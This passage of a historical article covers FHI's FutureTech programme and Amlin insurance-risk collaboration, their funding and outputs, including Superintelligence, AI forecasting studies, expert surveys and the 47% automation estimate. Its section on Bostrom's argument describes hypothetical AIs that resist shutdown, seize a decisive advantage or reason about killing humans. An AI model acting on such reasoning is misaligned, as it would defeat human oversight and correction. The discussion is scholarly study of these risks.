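# The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and the FHI–Amlin collaboration on the systemic risk of modelling

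## What the two programmes were, who paid for them and who worked in them

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech) and the FHI–Amlin Research Collaboration on Systemic Risk of Modelling were two research programmes at the University of Oxford in the first half of the 2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed both from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group that he also ran. FutureTech studied how technology might develop over the coming decades and how it would affect society. Its main funder was the Oxford Martin School, a body within the university that funds interdisciplinary research. The insurance company Amlin paid for the second programme, which studied whether the insurance market could fail as a whole because so many firms rely on the same computer models of risk.

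### FHI and the Oxford Martin School

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, with researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. One of its main subjects was existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The fullest account of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report written as FHI closed. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since January 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

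FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Most of the money went elsewhere, and FHI's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. The gift set up the James Martin 21st Century School, which was renamed the Oxford Martin School in 2010. Within the School, FHI's job was to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes took narrower topics.

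The School picks its research teams by competition. Its brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century* gives four criteria: the global scale of the topic, the quality of the people, the likely effect outside academia and what the work would add to the School. In March 2009 Martin offered a further $50 million if other donors matched it. They did, and nineteen new programmes followed. By winter 2010 the School had thirty institutes and programmes, including "Future Technologies", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2010).

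### FutureTech

The School announced on 26 August 2010, in *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies*, that it had approved the programme. Research was to begin in the coming academic year and focus first on the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks. Bostrom was to direct the group with Bill Roscoe, a computer scientist who co-directed the School's Institute for the Future of Computing. The physicist David Deutsch, of Oxford's Centre for Quantum Computation, was to be a senior adviser. The School's later brochure lists Bostrom as the only director.

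In *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the Oxford Martin School said the programme aimed to predict and analyse the long-range paths and limits of transformative technologies, and to work out how best to prepare for their effects on society, good and bad. Its horizon was "thirty, forty or fifty years from now". The staff would study a few technologies in detail, including machine superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest). They would look more broadly at human enhancement, synthetic biology and biosecurity, and surveillance. They would also study how to get better at predicting technological change.

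The job advertisements show how the programme divided this wide remit. It first sought two postdoctoral fellows in early 2011, one in philosophy and one in computer science, cognitive science or mathematics. Notices from early 2012 listed the research areas as the future of computing and machine intelligence, existential risks, and "predictive and evaluative uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about what will happen and about how good or bad it would be. One of these notices, which Sandberg forwarded to a mailing list in *Oxford* (2012), offered a three-year Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on machine superintelligence at a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. The fellow would study the impacts, risks and foundations of machine intelligence but would not build AI applications. *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, which followed a month later, advertised a shorter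 post, one year full-time or two years part-time, on the socio-economic and strategic effects of new technology, open to economists, political scientists, lawyers and sociologists.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the programme day to day. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the safety of AI systems, held the Tamas fellowship. According to the wiki *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong joined FHI in September 2011, the month FutureTech launched, and the economist Carl Frey and the philosopher Vincent Müller arrived in 2013. Sandberg says that Müller came because of the programme and credits him with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences. FutureTech and FHI proper were barely separate, since they shared a director and rooms. The School counts Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among FutureTech's results, along with the paper in which Frey and the engineer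 Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

Published sources give different dates for FutureTech. The School says that it established the programme in 2011 and that the grant ended in 2015. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* gives 2011 to 2014 for both the grant and his time as director. Sandberg says that FHI secured the money in 2011 and received it between 2012 and 2014. The start dates do not really conflict, since approval came in 2010, the grant and the launch in 2011, and most of the spending from 2012.

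FutureTech's end date is harder to establish. According to call notes published by Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, two large projects were then supplying more than 80% of FHI's money, one until August 2015 and the other until April 2016. The second date fits the three-year Amlin grant, so the first project is almost certainly FutureTech, which would have run for four years from September 2011. It is unclear why Bostrom and Sandberg both give 2014 as the end date; perhaps that was the original term.

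### The Amlin collaboration

Insurers that cover hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and the reinsurers who insure them, price much of that business with catastrophe models, software that estimates how likely such events are and how much they would cost. The leading models are complex and imperfect, and many firms use the same ones. Amlin came to FHI with the worry that if the whole market relied on the same few models, their errors could cause a collapse like the 2007–08 financial crisis. Systemic risk is risk that arises from how the parts of a system interact rather than from a fault in any one part. The "systemic risk of modelling" in the programme's title is the risk that many firms go wrong together because they use the same or similar models, or misuse their models in the same way.

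FHI and Amlin announced their collaboration on 30 May 2013. According to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013), Amlin would fund three full-time researchers and a project leader for three years, under Bostrom's direction. Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, said the company expected the whole industry to benefit and intended to share the findings.

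The first research team consisted of Sandberg, Armstrong and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who joined FHI that June. None of them came from insurance. A vacancy notice for the project leader, with a closing date of 19 July 2013, set out the subtopics the team was likely to take up:

- how individually rational agents can misbehave once they belong to a larger network
- decision-making under uncertainty
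- the cognitive biases that appear when people deal with large risks, or with the chain of information that feeds a catastrophe model
- how to model potential existential risks

The last item has little to do with pricing hurricane insurance. It was FHI's own subject, and its inclusion suggests that the institute hoped to use the insurer's grant for some of its core work. According to the notice, the project leader was also expected to find new sources of funding and contribute to projects across FHI.

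Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had a master's degree in biomathematics, became the collaboration's academic project manager, according to the profile *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* by the Cambridge policy network CSaP. Feng Zhou joined as a research fellow in 2015. From Amlin, Beale and J. B. Crozet, the company's head of underwriting modelling, took part.

This programme, too, has more than one starting date. FHI and Amlin held a conference on systemic risk in February 2014, and the School later dated the start of their joint work to the beginning of that year, in *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). But in *Assessing the dangers inherent in systemic risk modelling* (2014), it had reported a launch in November 2014. The launch was a London briefing where Sandberg and Crozet debated whether modelling was "the ultimate solution or part of the problem" with Andrew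 Coburn of Risk Management Solutions, a firm that sells catastrophe models. The most likely sequence is a contract and hiring in 2013, joint research from early 2014 and a presentation to the industry that autumn. The white paper, which included a scorecard for measuring the risk, followed in November 2015, towards the end of the grant.

### The money

Sandberg gives the funding for both programmes in a note to his report, and most of his figures correspond to entries in the list of grants in Bostrom's CV.

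| Payer | Purpose | Sandberg's figure | Bostrom's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin and the School | FHI itself | £1.3m, 2006–2012 | $1,632,000 (2005); £309,000 (2009–2011); £108,000 (2012) |
| Oxford Martin School | FutureTech | £1.2m, 2012–2014 | £1.2m, 2011–2014 |
| Unnamed private donor | FutureTech | £225,000 | £225,000, 2011–2013 |
| Amlin | Amlin collaboration | £0.9m, 2013–2016 | £900,000, 2013–2016 |
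| Private individuals | FHI | £760,000 before 2016 | Many gifts, among them another £225,000, 2012–2015 |

The two men's figures agree well. Even the first row matches, since $1,632,000 was worth roughly £900,000 in 2005 and the three entries total about £1.3 million. Neither man names the donor of FutureTech's £225,000.

Sandberg also summarises FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 as 60% from the Martin School (including FutureTech), 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The exact shares depend on whether the £760,000 from individuals already includes FutureTech's £225,000. If it does, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. If it doesn't, the total is about £4.39 million and the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%. The first reading fits better, though both give 60/20/20 when rounded to the nearest ten. Bostrom's list also gives the first reading some support, because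 the private gifts he dates before 2015 add up to about £780,000, by a rough conversion of the dollar amounts, only if the £225,000 is included.

On either reading, Sandberg's split omits some of FHI's funding. The European Union funded the institute's first major project, a study of human enhancement in 2006–2008, and the European Research Council awarded it a €2 million grant in 2015. Because Sandberg counts neither, his percentages overstate how much of FHI's total income came from the funders in his note.

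FHI's budget also helps to date the end of FutureTech, because it fits a four-year grant better than a three-year one. In April 2014 the annual budget was about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. If spending was even, FutureTech's £1.2 million over four years and Amlin's £0.9 million over three years each provided £300,000 a year. Together they made up about 86% of the budget, in line with the "more than 80%" that Ó hÉigeartaigh reported. Had FutureTech's grant lasted only three years, the two would have covered the entire £700,000, leaving no room for the other income he mentioned, which included a large donation from Alexander Tamas for Dewey's fellowship.

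### Why a small institute took money tied to set topics

Sandberg, who worked on the project, concedes that the partnership between an insurer and an institute devoted to the fate of humanity "was not a natural fit". He believes it was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry. FHI's finances largely explain it. In its early years the institute could pay only three researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics just to cover the bills. Sandberg quotes a member of FHI who defended the institute's scattered output in an online discussion in 2011. Without private donations, the member wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that funding came with obligations to do particular work. The member also feared that private donors would see the less relevant work and decide not to give.

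FHI's finances were even tighter by 2013. The School's direct funding of FHI, which was separate from its funding of FutureTech, had ended in 2012. In December 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh told prospective donors that one grant had run out, that FHI had failed to win another to replace it, and that it had depended heavily on the insurance deal to keep key researchers and core staff. The year before, FHI had emptied its reserve fund to keep Armstrong and Sandberg. Both were then on the first Amlin team, so the insurer's grant seems to have saved existing posts at least as much as it created new ones.

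Ó hÉigeartaigh had other reasons for wanting the deal. Amlin's money would not have gone to any other organisation working on existential risk, so FHI was not taking funding from its allies. Good research on a conventional risk might also lend credibility to the institute's more speculative work and bring it to the attention of influential people who would otherwise never see it. He accepted that the project diverted some staff time, but he thought FHI would still produce more research on existential risk with the grant than without it. He was raising funds, so his arguments should be treated with some caution, but the financial pressure behind them is well attested.

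Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that only Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, and that the others were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". Beckstead was himself on FHI's staff and warned readers of his bias. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds. A researcher cost roughly £77,000 a year, including travel, events and a share of administration, so this unrestricted money would have paid for one researcher for about sixteen months.

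When FutureTech ended, the research on automation continued at the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment, later the Programme on the Future of Work, and the research on AI continued at FHI under new grants. FHI moved the insurance work to a further collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, eased FHI's shortage of unrestricted funds with a £1.6 million grant for general support. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into its reserves.

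## Arguments and forecasts about advanced AI

Because nobody could experiment on a superintelligent machine in 2011, FutureTech's researchers argued from first principles, reviewed sixty years of predictions about AI, and asked people in the field what they expected. Most of this work carries both FHI's name and the programme's. The Oxford Martin School also lists three titles less closely related to AI. *Radical Abundance*, by Eric Drexler, is about nanotechnology that would build things with atomic precision. In "Constructor theory", David Deutsch proposes restating physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom argues that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal, because so many future lives depend on it.

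### How *Superintelligence* came about

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon grew into a separate book because the problem of self-improving machines was much deeper than expected. Attendees received an early manuscript at the first Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, which was FHI's first conference on AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company, spoke there. A study group at FHI discussed later drafts and also wrote its own papers. Oxford University Press published the book as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014.

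Work on the book had therefore been under way for about two years when FutureTech opened in September 2011, and FHI deserves at least as much credit for it. The School's own assessment is that the success of the book and of other work by members confirmed the programme "as leading the academic field" on the risks of AI. Its evidence is that the book sold well, that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Martin Rees recommended it, and that Musk gave $10 million to research on AI risk. This shows influence rather than academic standing. Some of the main ideas also came from outside Oxford, notably from the American researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008.

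In December 2012 FHI hosted AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability), and added its own conference, AGI Impacts. Only seven of the 111 participants came for AGI Impacts alone, so most of the people discussing the risks were trying to build the technology. In September 2013 FHI hosted the conference Philosophy and Theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote address.

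### The argument of the book

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which he had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at finding means, which doesn't determine the end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making more paperclips as its only final goal.

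He also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that an agent will usually achieve its final goal better, whatever that goal is, if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Nobody has to program these aims in. A machine built to make paperclips can't make any more once someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

Neither thesis implies a catastrophe, since people could restrain or repair a machine only slightly cleverer than they were. In the book Bostrom therefore adds that a machine of roughly human ability might improve its own design, that the improved version might do the same, and that this process might reach superintelligence within days or even hours. The first project to achieve superintelligence could then have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could stop it. If its machine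 had the wrong goals, nobody could correct them afterwards. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that progress would be this fast, but much of his case for solving the problem in advance depends on the possibility.

Vincent Müller, whom FutureTech had brought to Oxford, later criticised the argument. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on its own, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means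 to a given end. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on moral grounds, and change them, so a mind that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program. Those who warn of existential risk readily suppose it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can look beyond the board and see that its power supply is relevant can presumably also question its goal. They accept that purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage through bad design or use.

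In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the program could question its goal and would still keep it. He argued that a machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and the only one it has is its current goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will nearly always keep its goal. It would switch only if switching served the old goal, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and offered a mountain of paperclips if it did. The Go program can also consider the thought that killing all humans is bad. But if "bad" means "fewer wins at Go", the thought is false when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent program will reject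 it.

The dispute is about whether "bad" could mean anything else to such a machine. The objection succeeds only if some moral truths hold whatever an agent wants, and if knowing them would motivate a machine that didn't already care about them. Häggström leaves some questions about moral truth open, but this doesn't undermine his reply, because Bostrom concludes only that there is a risk, and a risk remains as long as either condition might fail. Häggström's reply is weaker where it assumes that the machine has one definite final goal. He attributes people's readiness to change their aims to confusion about what they ultimately want, and a machine with the same confusion might change its aims too.

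### The unilateralist's curse

*Superintelligence* is largely about what happens if one project gets far ahead. FutureTech's researchers also studied situations in which many parties can each take the same risky step. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013) describes a problem that arises in these situations even when every party means well. Bostrom and Sandberg listed affiliations with both FutureTech and FHI, and Tom Douglas with FHI alone. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016), acknowledges funding from the Oxford Martin School and the Wellcome Trust. Its examples include gene drives, leaked documents and the 1859 release of rabbits in Australia, but not AI.

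Suppose five laboratories have each made the same dangerous discovery. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With twenty parties, it would be about 88%. In one of the paper's scenarios, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the climate by releasing sulphate aerosols.

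If each of N agents errs with probability p, and they err independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each agent sees the true value of the act plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the act's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent will go ahead about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that someone does is about 50%. The most optimistic estimate decides whether anyone acts, and it tends to become more optimistic as the group grows. Auction theorists know the same effect as the winner's curse, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. The effect can also work in reverse when every party has a veto, because the most pessimistic one can block a good measure.

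The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which agents in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to share information and reasoning first, though that may be impractical or may itself reveal the secret. A second is for each agent to assume that its own estimate is the highest and discount it. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. A third is for agents to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, a law or a single member. In the case of the five laboratories, leaving the decision to one of them cuts the chance of a wrong publication from 41% to 10%. A majority vote cuts it to about 0.9%, since three of the five would have to err.

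Conformity also stops people who are right when most of their peers are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The 0.9% figure depends on errors being independent, and officials who share a career and a culture are likely to share their errors. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might sometimes include outsiders. They also admit that, on the historical record, it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. But they argue that people in earlier centuries may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so that the curse was a useful counterweight then and is less useful in modern science, which rewards originality.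 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, somewhat overstates their admission by treating it as a concession that history is against them.

### Sixty years of predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to learn from past cases how far to trust predictions about AI, including Bostrom's. They wrote the paper for the proceedings of AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, according to the forum post *AI prediction case study 1*. The School lists it among FutureTech's publications. They thank the School, FHI and the Singularity Institute, an American group that worked on AI risk.

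They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000"
- scenarios, which describe what would follow if some condition held
- plans, which give a method for reaching a goal
- "issues and metastatements", which cover obstacles, claims of impossibility and general claims about AI

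They also classify predictions by their support, which may be a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. To test a trend, they ask whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power, holds up well because it has survived several changes of technology. The economist Robin Hanson's attempt to date an AI revolution from the spacing of earlier revolutions, such as those in farming and industry, is less robust because a different climate or less coal could have moved those dates.

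Two of the five case studies show why credentials would have been a poor guide to AI predictions in 1965. Leading experts wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They had broken the problem into sensible parts and expected ten men to make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as language and abstraction, but they were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, wrote in 1965 that the optimism would fade and that ambiguity in language would defeat the programs of the day. He was largely right, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

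John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980 is a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Searle meant it to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he set no limit on what machines could do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that programs built on labelled symbols would fail, and they did. Another was that brain-like components would work better than ordinary computers, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge that one. The evidence since then is mixed, because the leading AI systems of 2026 use neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, but run them on digital chips.

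"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" assessed the record of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 172 predictions for 2009, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them. They marked 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. The paper judged this impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were. In his own reviews, Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 predictions and 127 out of 147. The paper concluded that his model of exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

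The last case is the closest to *Superintelligence*. Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" is one source of the idea of instrumental convergence. Armstrong and colleagues think it almost certain that an AI could develop drives to protect itself and gain power. The claim that most AIs would do so is stronger and needs further assumptions, such as that their goals would be simple and that they would sacrifice everything else to them. People, after all, often turn down power and self-improvement. Bostrom's version has the same gap between what an AI could do and what most would do, so it works better as a warning than as a forecast.

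The authors were most critical of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which they concluded contain "little useful information". Their database held 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave such a date. Even without the dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This fits research on expertise, which finds that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none.

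Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both of the groups being compared. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the error and blamed a miscommunication over the coding. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers in artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The groups do differ, but this doesn't show that any of them is accurate, and the wide scatter of predictions and the lack of feedback remain good reasons to distrust them.

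Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished progress through "grind", which managers can often schedule, from progress that needs new insight. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture. They wrote that predicted dates for AI would be much less reliable if building it was as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### What experts expected in 2012–2013

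Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for forecasts, though they knew that such forecasts tend to be poor. They said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of the field. The School's list of FutureTech's work omits the survey, but the questionnaire linked to the programme's website, and the invitation letter promised results there and in *Superintelligence*. It is therefore reasonable to count the survey as FutureTech's joint work with FHI.

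The survey ran from November 2012 to about May 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

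| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
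| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

The median respondent put the 10% chance at 2022 and the 90% chance at 2075. The median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans was 75% within thirty years of reaching that level, but only 10% within two years. Most respondents therefore thought the very fast transition in Bostrom's argument was unlikely. The 31% for a bad outcome is the average probability respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected one. It includes 18% for an existential catastrophe.

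These totals depend heavily on who answered. Attendees of two conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Müller had organised one of the conferences and FHI had hosted the other, and many of the people at AGI-12 were committed to building general AI. Based on the group averages, conference attendees put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 22%, and the other two groups put it at about 7%. People who thought the whole subject confused may also have declined to answer. Dreyfus declined, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that sceptics were missing, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

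The respondents' median year for a 10% chance has passed, and their median year for an even chance is still fourteen years away. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do not yet do most human jobs, many of which are manual. Respondents predicted the methods less well. When asked which approaches would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets, but today's systems came from neural networks trained on very large datasets.

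Grace later ran much larger surveys, with thousands of published AI researchers. In 2023 their median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in her 2022 survey. Her definition was stricter, requiring machines to outperform people at every task, so the two medians are not directly comparable. The 2022 respondents had also expected AI to begin writing simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

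## The estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. To assess which existing jobs computers could take over, they used a statistical model to extend the judgements of a small group of specialists to nearly the whole US workforce. FutureTech and Oxford's engineering department had hosted the workshop behind the study, and Frey and Osborne thanked Bostrom, Armstrong, Sandberg and others from the programme for suggestions. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a version of the paper online in 2016 and in print in 2017.

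### From a job description to a probability

Economists had usually divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which don't. Computers had mostly replaced people in the first kind. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made this division out of date. In 2004 two economists had used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to reduce to rules, and six years later Google announced that it had cars that drove themselves. Given enough data, Frey and Osborne argued, computers could already do almost any task that avoided three "engineering bottlenecks":

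- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room
- creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable
- social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others

They expressed the idea as a production function, Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β, where Q is output, L_S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital, L_NS is labour in the bottleneck tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the equation adds L_S and C, computers can directly replace workers in the first group of tasks. As computers get cheaper, workers move to the bottleneck tasks. They used the equation to explain why the bottlenecks matter, but calculated the 47% separately.

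Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities it requires on common scales. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations. They merged some to match the official employment statistics and dropped those without data. This left 702 occupations, which accounted for 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment.

Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read each description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, assuming plenty of relevant data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought every task in it could be automated, and a 0 otherwise. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 37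 of the 70 got a 1.

Next they picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. Most of the ratings measure the level of ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level and open-heart surgery a high level.

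Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases, to estimate how the labels depended on the nine ratings. The classifier gives each occupation a hidden score, f, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2.75 gives 94%. They modelled f with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores and allows more complicated relationships than the weighted sum of ratings used in ordinary logistic regression. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled occupations gets a probability close to 50%.

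To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random occupation labelled 1 above a random one labelled 0. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression.

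The classifier's result could contradict the label that people had given an occupation, as it did for waiters. The group gave the job a 0 after reading its description, so they must have thought that a machine couldn't do at least one of its tasks. The classifier used only the nine ratings, and those for waiters were similar enough to the ratings of automatable occupations that it gave waiters a probability of 0.94, the same as accountants and paralegals. Frey and Osborne had allowed for this by treating their labels as fallible measurements that the model could correct. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) said that the classifier "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. But one chain shows only that some restaurants can operate without waiters.

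Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. This put 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. At the 0.7 cut-off, the model's classifications differed from nine of the 70 labels. Seven occupations labelled 1, including bus drivers, fell below the cut-off, and two labelled 0, waiters and "hunters and trappers", were above it.

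Most workers in transport, office support and production were in the high-risk group, along with many in sales and services. Managers, teachers, doctors and scientists were mostly at low risk. The probabilities ranged from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers, and tended to be higher in occupations with lower pay and less education. In earlier decades computers had mainly displaced people in middle-income jobs, so Frey and Osborne were predicting a shift towards lower-paid workers.

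### What the 47% means

The 47% figure is the share of US jobs in 2010 that were in occupations to which the model assigned a high probability of being technically automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It is not a forecast of unemployment. It also differs from the expected number of automatable jobs, because it includes all waiters' jobs, which had a 0.94 probability of being automatable, and excludes all hotel maids' jobs, which had a probability of 0.69.

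Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. That would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which they left out. They also ignored new jobs that technology might create. They cited Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of AI forecasts when discussing the difficulty of predicting technology.

Sandberg calls the claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Frey and Osborne caused some of the misunderstanding by writing that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and by suggesting that the probabilities could be read as a rough timeline, with two waves of automation separated by a plateau. But the labels used to train the model contained no dates, so the model could not predict when occupations would be automated. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and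 Borland (2019) think the apparent plateau is much more likely to be a product of the statistical method, which pushed most probabilities towards 0 or 1.

In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They compared it with an imaginary assessment made in 1900, when farming employed over 40% of the workforce. Farming now employs less than 2%. The decline did not cause mass unemployment, but it took about a century rather than a decade or two.

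### Jobs as bundles of tasks

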